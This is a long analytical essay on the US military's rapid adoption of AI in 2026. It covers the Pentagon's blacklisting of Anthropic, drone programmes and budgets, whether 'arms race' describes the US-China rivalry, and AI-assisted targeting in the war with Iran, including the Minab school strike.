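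The courts reversed part of this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the label under one of the two laws Hegseth had used, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not bar its contractors from unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that this law does not require bad intent (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), while the dissenting judge thought that it does.

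Contractors may therefore use Claude for their other customers but not in their work for the Pentagon. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Meanwhile the Pentagon kept using Claude. In September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all work on the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of Project Maven, had moved months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that analysts were still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran about a week before the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

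The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, also used Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. Kanchwala (2026) reported this in April in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Despite Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'*. By June, about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to a newer version in June after the White House imposed limits. But one of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Mythos throughout the dispute.

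This is hard to reconcile with the March memo's warning that Anthropic's AI posed an unacceptable risk in all Pentagon systems. A defender of the policy could reply that a refusal matters less when an analyst is looking for software flaws than when troops are under fire, but that would be a good argument for restricting Claude only in some uses, and the memo covered all of them.

### Haste, dependence or both

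The dispute shows the Pentagon's dependence on a single supplier more clearly than its haste. In March Anthropic was still the only company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind. Replacing Claude took more than seven months, and Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC this showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Hegseth's order required designs with easily replaceable parts, but the systems already in use evidently did not meet that standard.

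Hegseth also acted in haste. Before a replacement was ready, he ordered the removal of software that his forces were about to rely on in a war. A former senior official told the BBC of concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Ambition for dominance cannot fully explain the order, since a government that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to give up a tool that its analysts considered critical. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. But Michael says that Maven users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT and find Grok much faster, so the loss may have been small.

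By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems. This makes it less dependent on any one of them, though not on the commercial industry as a whole. Although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, the company announced an agreement on 27 October giving federal, state and local agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

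### Speed and testing

Supporters of rapid adoption can point out that China's PLA was already asking for AI tools at short notice well before Hegseth's order, so those requests can't be a reaction to it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Delay also does harm that nobody records as an accident, such as when analysts miss something because they are reading by hand material that a program could have sorted.

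American military procurement is slow. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, an official says some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver. Access to the latest chatbot will not make a factory work faster, though better forecasts could help buyers order parts earlier. The Pentagon's order can do more about delays in approving software.

The case against the order is strongest where a mistake is hard to notice or reverse. A soldier can correct a bad memo before sending it, but nobody can undo a strike on a misidentified building that an officer approved because the program is usually right. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should mean AI that works in operations, because testing shows users a system's strengths and limits. This fits Steckler's argument about trust, since troops who don't know when to rely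 on a system will either ignore it or rely on it too much.

A similar rush occurred at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the inspector general found that leaders gave clinical staff AI chat tools without adequate safeguards, and that their emphasis on "reducing barriers to innovation" had influenced decisions about oversight. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the department had no way to identify patient records written with AI to check them for errors later. The case suggests what can happen when officials treat safeguards as barriers. It also weakens the argument that the pursuit of military dominance drives the rush to adopt AI, because a health service for veterans has no foreign rival to outpace. Some of the Pentagon's haste probably comes from the administration's general enthusiasm for AI.

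Even Stanley said in September that putting AI into everything "scares me", mainly because computing capacity is scarce. He wants models that are the right size for each task. But funding systems according to use rewards unnecessary queries, which take capacity from people who need it.

Speed and testing conflict less when paperwork causes the delay. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents that prepare some of the security approval documents that people now type by hand. This could shorten the wait without removing any tests, as long as someone checks what the agents write.

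## Autonomous drones: the 2025 Beijing parade and the American response

Drones are easier to show off to a rival than an office chatbot like GenAI.mil, and in September 2025 China paraded several new types through Beijing. American officials reportedly concluded that the United States had fallen behind, and a factory in Ohio began making similar aircraft ahead of schedule. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to increase funding for its autonomous warfare group about 240-fold. Much of the American effort began before the parade, however, so it was not simply a reaction to it.

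### Replicator, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within two years. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks said they would help overcome the Chinese military's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials also drew on the example of Ukraine, which was using perhaps 10,000 cheap drones and similar systems a month against a larger army.

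Many cheap machines are harder to destroy than a few expensive ones. Even a drone that never reaches its target is useful if the enemy has to fire an interceptor that costs more than the drone. A witness told the House Armed Services Committee in October 2023 that the idea was perhaps "lagging or reactive", since cheap drones had already changed wars in Nagorno-Karabakh, Ethiopia and Ukraine.

The Pentagon secured about $500 million for Replicator. By the summer of 2025 it had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), found that some of the drones were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them. The Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, performed poorly when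 jammed. It cost about $100,000, so all $500 million would have bought about 5,000 of them.

The AI software was a particular weakness. In exercises it often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles, and the Pentagon struggled to buy programs that could command large numbers of different drones. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which had sold drones to Replicator, told the Journal that "big picture, I don't think it was that bad". Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the problems were, because the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified and has no public version.

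In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

### Drone dominance before the parade

The American push for small drones also predates the parade. President Trump signed an order on "drone dominance" on 6 June 2025, and Hegseth followed it on 10 July with a memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025). His reasons for hurrying were that drones were causing most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that America's adversaries together made millions of cheap drones a year.

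Hegseth admitted that America's adversaries had a head start in small drones. He promised every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026 and American "dominance" in small drones by the end of 2027, without first setting a goal of catching up. To meet these deadlines, he let colonels buy and test small drones themselves, told the services to treat them as consumables like ammunition, and had officials rate contracting officers partly on speed of delivery.

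Congress had already provided $1 billion in a 2025 budget law. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to spend it on about 340,000 small attack drones over two years, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each (Lopez, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). By June 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for "more than 200,000" at about $3,000 each.

Companies compete for the orders in a series of trials, in which soldiers fly the drones and a public leaderboard ranks them. The winners of the first trial, which ended in March 2026, had four and a half months to deliver their orders. Five months later they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 percent, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). At $5,000 each, the delivered drones would be worth about $67 million.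 American law bars the military from using Chinese motors, batteries, chips and other parts, and a shortage of parts from elsewhere probably caused the delay.

Even so, this was much faster than Replicator, partly because the Pentagon was now buying simpler drones at a twentieth of the price of a Switchblade. Many of these drones also contain little AI. Neros's Archer AI, which won one category in the second round, can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Because a person still picks the target, it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros in that round.

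### What China showed in Beijing

On 3 September 2025 Xi Jinping watched the parade with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un. The parade included several large combat drones, which are closer to fighter aircraft than to the small drones in Hegseth's memo. The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that Chinese state television described at least one as a "loyal wingman", a stealthy drone that can attack alongside crewed jets. Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese military commentator, said that new drones for air-to-air combat relied less on remote control and more on "autonomous decision-making", according to DefenseMirror's *Wingman, Air Superiority Drones Debut at China’s V-Day Parade*.

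Nobody watching could check these statements. The drone that drew most attention was about the size of China's J-10 fighter, and TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* said it might already be able to fly or might be "a very authentic mock-up". Army Recognition (2025) also could not tell which of the drones were in service, but noted that some earlier Chinese concepts, including the GJ-11 stealth drone, had become real aircraft. Dismissing the display as theatre would therefore have been a mistake.

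China may have been responding to the United States, whose Air Force already had a programme for such drones, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that at least two of the Chinese wingmen resembled Western designs, but that two other aircraft seemed faster, longer-ranged and able to carry more than observers expected. The resemblance is weak evidence that China was reacting to the American programme, because engineers working on the same problem often reach similar shapes.

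### How a parade feeds worst-case estimates

Satellite images had revealed several of the drones while China was still preparing the parade, but they could not show the drones' software. FlightGlobal's *Inside the PLA’s push for collaborative combat aircraft* argues that the real competition is in software. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that states can compare numbers of ships, tanks and aircraft but may have no way to find out whose swarming algorithm is better except by fighting.

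Uncertainty of this kind tends to push estimates upwards, even when the analysts are sensible. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's drone works as advertised. Preparing for it costs 10, and facing it unprepared would mean a loss of 50. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of 15, so the government should prepare, even though the analysts think the drone probably doesn't work. In this example, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 20 percent. If the government also wants dominance, and counts losing its lead as a further loss of 50, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

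The rival then sees the new factories and budgets but not the doubts behind them, and can make the same calculation. Intelligence officials told Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian (*US, China race to build AI weapons*) that Chinese, American and Russian operatives watch one another's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals for clues. The missile scare of the 1950s ended when the Americans learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but it is harder to see how a similar discovery could end a scare about software.

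A display might deter a rival, and Luckey told Frenkel and colleagues that China, Russia and the United States were building AI weapons for deterrence. But deterrence through ambiguity works by making the rival fear the worst, which also gives it a reason to build more.

### Three months in Ohio

Three American defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that after the parade the Pentagon concluded its combat drone programme was behind China's. It also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. Officials pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril began making self-flying combat drones, which look similar to the Chinese ones, at a plant near Columbus. A defence official said production started three months early as part of the effort to close the gap.

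This is the clearest American reaction to the parade, but it is modest. The company had already scheduled the plant and the aircraft, so the parade can explain at most the three months by which it beat that schedule, and perhaps not all of them. The officials are anonymous, and people who want money for drones have a reason to say that the country is behind. Frenkel and colleagues found it unclear which country led, since many programmes are still in development and the budgets are secret.

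The reaction fits a doctrine of dominance. The United States had the strongest air force in the world and was already developing similar aircraft, yet officials treated a possible gap in one type of aircraft as urgent.

### What the Pentagon asked for and what Congress approved

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, up from $225.9 million the year before. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, called it the largest commitment to autonomous warfare in history, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

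The jump from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion is smaller than it looks. The larger figure covers buying, research, training and maintenance in several programmes across the armed services, as Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* reports, whereas the smaller one went to a single small office. Frenkel and colleagues give a figure of over $13 billion for autonomous systems in the Pentagon's "latest budget", apparently the previous year's. The two categories may not match exactly, but the real increase is probably closer to fourfold than 240-fold.

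Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular defence budget. The rest was in a proposed $350 billion reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The group would have had up to five years to commit the money, which made sense because it had too few contracting staff to do so in one. But nearly the whole plan then depended on the reconciliation bill, which Congress never passed.

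| Money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023 and 2024 | About $500 million | Secured |
| Small attack drones | $1 billion over two years | Enacted in 2025; deliveries under way |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 | $225.9 million | Allocated |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested |
| House committee's bill for the group | $1 billion | Not law |
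| Senate committee's bill for the group | $3 billion in added funds | Not law |

The House Appropriations Committee called the reconciliation route "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee moved $3 billion of the money into the regular budget. Even if that is in addition to the $1 billion already there, the total is only about 7 percent of the request. Neither committee rejected drones. The Senate committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon was slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields, but it wanted steady annual funding rather than "one-time infusions of cash".

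On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option, though he still hoped to find the money through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. That same day, Hegseth was still asking Congress to fund "autonomy and drone dominance". A planner in Beijing, or anyone else, who judged the scale of American policy by the request would have overestimated it many times over.

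### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots through all the armed services. He drew his main lesson from Ukraine and said the important thing was a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not any particular drone (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent's account of his reasons does not mention China's parade. Hegseth did speak of "military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come", but he was describing a separate project on future technologies.

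The command does not exist yet. Hegseth set a target date of 1 October 2027 and gave a small team, Project Agincourt, a year to prepare for it. The president can create a combatant command without a new law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command. But in early December the head of the House Armed Services Committee cast doubt on the plan, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

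Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, thinks the design is wrong. Combatant commands normally operate forces, but he would prefer an agency that develops drones and hands them to the services, as the Missile Defense Agency does with its systems. He thinks it would be "a very bad idea" for a distant headquarters to run drone operations for everyone, because drones have to work closely with nearby troops (reported in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*).

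Hegseth also began to introduce new military job categories and career paths for specialists in autonomous systems, which is a strong point of his plan. Horowitz's history of the aircraft carrier suggests that adoption of new weapons stalls when nobody can win promotion by mastering them. If the Pentagon follows through, these changes may do more for adoption than another large order of drones.

### Does "arms race" fit?

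Frenkel and colleagues describe the parade and the Ohio plant as part of an "escalating global arms race". If one side had stopped, the other might have slowed some programmes but not others.

The American push for small drones was probably not a response to China. The United States had watched small drones dominate the war in Ukraine and, by 2026, had faced Iranian ones itself. Its squads would want them against almost any enemy. China still affects which units get them first, since Hegseth gave priority to those in the Indo-Pacific. Replicator was more of a response to a rival, but Hicks designed it to offset China's numbers, including its ordinary ships and missiles, and was not reacting to Chinese AI.

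Large combat drones come closest to an arms race. China and the United States have both built aircraft of this kind, and an official said the United States sped up its work after seeing China's. But the visible speed-up was only three months, and the only evidence that China was reacting to the American programme is the shape of some of its aircraft.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars speed up military AI competition among great powers by testing new capabilities and spreading them. Neither "arms race" nor "parallel modernisation" captures this cause well. It fits small drones, since the American and Chinese militaries have both studied the war in Ukraine. The two militaries might well have bought similar equipment without watching each other, though watching each other gave them a reason to hurry.

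### An adoption competition

Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term for the rivalry in military AI generally. He told Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, which he considers too little for a spending race. He sees the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that best learns to use a technology available to both. He draws a comparison with tanks, arguing that working out how to use them mattered more than having the first or the best ones.

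The 2027 request would have changed Scharre's percentage. It included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, which is about 3 percent of the total request of $1.45 trillion. Adding the $54.6 billion for drones brings the share to about 7 percent, but that overstates AI spending because the drone money also pays for airframes, motors and explosives. Both sums depended almost entirely on the reconciliation bill. The Senate committee's $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them is about 0.6 percent of its bill, and only part of that is for AI. Scharre's estimate still looks roughly right for the funding Congress had advanced by December.

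Scharre's larger argument depends less on the budget. Replicator had money but fielded little, partly because its software did not work with the forces' existing command systems. But a competition in adoption can also be an arms race, however little the two sides spend, if each adopts faster because of the other. Scharre himself fears an arms race in speed. He warns that if one side lets machines make worse but faster decisions, the other may feel it has to follow.

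Large numbers of drones add to that pressure. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each strike, approving 1,000 takes nearly three hours. Defense One reports growing concern in Congress that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is inadequate for this scale. The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which need not mean a person approving every strike. It is unclear how loosely the Pentagon will interpret "appropriate".

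### Attack or defence, strong or weak

Jervis argues that arms races are worse when attack has the advantage. The evidence is mixed on whether cheap drones give attackers that advantage, and the answer depends largely on what the attacker wants to do.

Drones seem to favour the defender on land. Scharre points out that the front lines in Ukraine have hardly moved, partly because neither side can gather troops for an assault without drones spotting them. The attacker does better against expensive targets. Hegseth complained in December 2025 about shooting down cheap drones with $2 million missiles, each of which costs 400 times as much as a $5,000 drone. By Jervis's spending test, that gives the attacker a very large advantage, though cheaper interceptors could reduce it. Drones therefore make it easier to destroy things but harder to take territory, which is somewhat reassuring about invasions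 but much less so about raids and surprise strikes.

Swarms could upset this balance. Scharre says that most drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled and do not cooperate with each other, but he expects that swarms will eventually be able to attack from several directions at once and react faster than people can. Swarms could also maintain self-repairing minefields, so it isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders would gain.

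It is clearer that cheap drones have helped the weaker side. Ukraine turned to them because it had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, and drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Scharre says Ukraine used drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage warships worth hundreds of millions and largely neutralise Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A country that relies on aircraft carriers and distant bases has more to lose from such weapons than one that mainly wants to keep those carriers away.

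Cheap drones also favour countries that can manufacture them in large numbers, which at present China can do better than the United States. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of small drones a year, largely from Chinese parts. The Pentagon is trying to create another source of parts, and has lent $800 million to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to make them. It is also putting more effort into software that can run on any cheap airframe, where it hopes American companies are ahead. If China can build more drones, better AI is the most obvious way for the United States to compensate, much as it was in the Third Offset.

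## The 2026 war with Iran as a test of AI superiority

On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth's order on AI dominance, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Israeli jets killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in Tehran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Scharre (2026) counts over 13,000 American strikes in the 39 days before a ceasefire in April. In the same period, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Despite the ceasefire, in early December Iran was still trying to keep the Strait of Hormuz closed to oil tankers, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

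The United States had far more aircraft, ships and money than Iran, so it would probably have controlled the air war without any AI. This makes the war a poor test of whether AI wins wars, though it is still a fairly good test of what AI adds to a campaign.

### What AI did in the campaign

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied on the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects the target, compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief,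 said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the data between them by hand.

Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helped the other parts work together and did not recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Both accounts could be right if Claude interpreted the commanders' requests and older software supplied the targets.

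| Step | What the software did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Maven combined data from many sensors into one picture | Stanley; the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed AI tools without naming them |
| Target identification | Maven recommended targets for the first day | Anonymous officials from a Pentagon inquiry |
| Planning | Maven matched targets with units and weapons; Israel's LOCHEM system set priorities among strikes | Stanley; the Israeli colonel whose unit was responsible for LOCHEM |
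| Damage assessment | AI helped to judge what a strike had destroyed | Press reports |

Israel's military set up an AI division after the country's first direct war with Iran, in June 2025, and in 2026 it used AI to plan missions, detect drones and make civilian alerts more accurate, according to Calcalist's *From drones to warnings*. The description of LOCHEM comes from an interview summarised in All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*.

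AI's contribution to the killing of Khamenei is harder to judge. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR (2026) that Israel found him by hacking traffic cameras in Tehran. Software may have sorted the footage, and Ynet's *The first AI war?* cites a +972 Magazine investigation that found AI also helped to analyse the communications of Iran's leaders. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes years of work by Israel's spies and hackers, and a late tip that a meeting had moved from the evening to the morning.

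### How much faster?

CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but other factors may have contributed to that total. The White House counted about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or some 340 a day, so the first day was about three times as busy as the average. Planners had prepared for that day, partly from lists that went back decades. A day's total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and the United States had assembled a very large force.

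An earlier exercise gives a cleaner comparison. In 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people and matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Although an exercise is easier than a war, this is good evidence that the software saves labour.

Other claims rest on little more than the word of people with a stake in them. An anonymous official said that language models made targeting another five times faster. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells the product, called the war the first large operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Israeli officials told Ynet that operations on this scale would be impossible without AI. But according to Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, more people were also working on Israel's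 list of possible targets in Iran, which grew by hundreds of percent after the 2025 war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's forces. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

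In March, the case for blaming people alone looked strong. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who thought that the compound was probably taken from an old target list, and that analysts had missed a school they could have found with an internet search. On this account, AI would have been less likely than a person to make the mistake.

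In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that the site, still labelled as a military facility, had been entered into Maven with other candidates and had come out as a recommended target for the first day. They said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, which has caught some anomalies.

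On this evidence, AI did not make the original error, but misplaced trust in AI removed a chance to catch the error. The evidence is still incomplete. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the November elections. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), AI's role was officially unresolved in late October.

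Much of the haste came from the war plan. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is very close to what Ullman and Wade called rapid dominance. The plan left less time to check targets, while Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site.

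Faster software can make checking worse by leaving reviewers less time for each target. Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day. They can spend two hours on each target if there are 100 a day, but only 12 minutes if there are 1,000. If one target in 500 is wrong and nobody catches it, the force makes one such mistake every five days at 100 targets a day and two every day at 1,000. The software may be as accurate as the people it replaced, but to keep the old standard of checking, the force would need ten times as many reviewers or a way to automate part of the review. Central Command had instead reduced its capacity for review.

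The American military made similar mistakes before it had these tools. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, cites the August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, and argues that whether AI had a part in the targeting is not the main problem.

AI had no known role in two other strikes that killed civilians. In Lamerd, on the same day as the Minab strike, missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. Experts working for the UN found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in both places, but Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd, according to ETV Bharat's *UN-Backed Experts Cite Possible US War Crimes In Iran Strikes* (2026). Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* reports that American strikes hit a wedding in the port of Kuhestak on 1 September, well after the ceasefire, and killed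 five civilians. The United States said it had been aiming at a nearby communications tower.

### Faster targeting and the aims of the war

The attempt to paralyse Iran did not work. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said that cyber and space operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". Yet in the first hours Iran mounted what an Army report calls the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. On 1 March an undetected drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

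The larger aims had also not been achieved. After six months, Iran's nuclear programme was unresolved and shipping through Hormuz was still disrupted (Ben Ari, 2026, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). In December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions. President Trump no longer thinks a deal is necessary, because he believes the blockade is enough to contain Iran. He may be right, but a blockade is an old method that depends little on fast targeting.

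According to shipping company data, at least 19 vessels came under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. That is a small number compared with 13,000 air strikes, but together with earlier attacks it helped to keep the price of oil more than 30 percent above its pre-war level. Maven can shorten the time between finding a launcher and destroying it, but it cannot determine whether destroying the launcher will persuade Iran to reopen the strait. Defense One cites a similar judgement by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who saw "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war.

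The campaign achieved superiority, then, but not the dominance that the Joint Chiefs had called for in 2000.

### Is the American lead shrinking?

Scharre argues in Foreign Affairs (2026) that stealth aircraft and precision weapons gave the United States a long lead because rivals could not easily obtain them. Almost anyone can obtain cheap drones and AI, however, because they come largely from commercial industry. He expects this to narrow the American advantage and doubts that any new offset strategy can restore it.

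His case is strongest on drones. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so one Patriot costs as much as 114 Shaheds. Some estimates put the Shahed at $7,000, which raises the number to 571. The United States used roughly half its Patriots and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. Iran also destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million, and the Air Force has only 15 left.

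Scharre points out that Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because Chinese companies train them on the outputs of American models. He expects that China's military will soon have models as capable as those the United States used against Iran, and that every other military will eventually get them. Restricting chip exports and the release of the most dangerous models could extend the American lead from three months to perhaps 18. After that, the advantage would go to whoever used the technology best.

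The war supports the first half of this argument much better than the second. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found that AI improved Iran's hacking, propaganda, targeting and surveillance but did not change its basic way of fighting. Iran held out without the most advanced AI. It mainly found ways to fight in which the American lead in AI mattered less, rather than closing that lead.

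Those who regard the campaign as proof of superiority can also reply that Iran could download a good language model and still lack the satellites, secure networks, trained staff and aircraft that made Maven useful. *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber*, from the Israeli research institute ICT, argues that AI and hacking have moved from supporting a campaign to forming part of its basic design. If so, AI may widen the lead of whichever side already has the most sensors and weapons to connect. The United States and Israel struck almost at will and killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day. Their failure to achieve more could be a fault of policy, which no technology could have fixed. The cost of shooting down drones may also fall. A Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, less than half the usual estimate for a Shahed, though still about twice the lowest estimate.

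This reply is convincing about Iran but much less so about China, which has its own satellites, aircraft and data centres and could make use of a good model. Scharre accepts that the United States still has the world's strongest armed forces. His remedy is to adopt AI faster. He welcomes Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, but he also wants safeguards and training because the models produce false information and tend to give users the answers they want.

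### The lessons that others drew

On 23 April, about two weeks after the ceasefire, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, published a commentary urging the PLA to speed up its use of AI. Liu (2026), in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, reports that the commentary called the war the first in which AI had served the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results. It said the war had "practically demonstrated and validated" AI's military value and that a rapid transformation was "inevitable".

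The recommendations call for AI to give early warning of an enemy's intentions, compare battle plans, predict which equipment parts will wear out, guide weapons through jamming and coordinate drone swarms, with people remaining in the loop. The PLA was already seeking to buy most of this in 2023 and 2024, so the war cannot have created the demand. It gave advocates a better argument, much as AlphaGo had ten years earlier. It is too early to tell whether the war has changed what the PLA buys.

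"Validated" is too strong a word. The campaign was fast and used AI, but observers in Beijing could not tell how it would have gone without AI. Iran's weaker air force and Israel's spies also explain part of the result.

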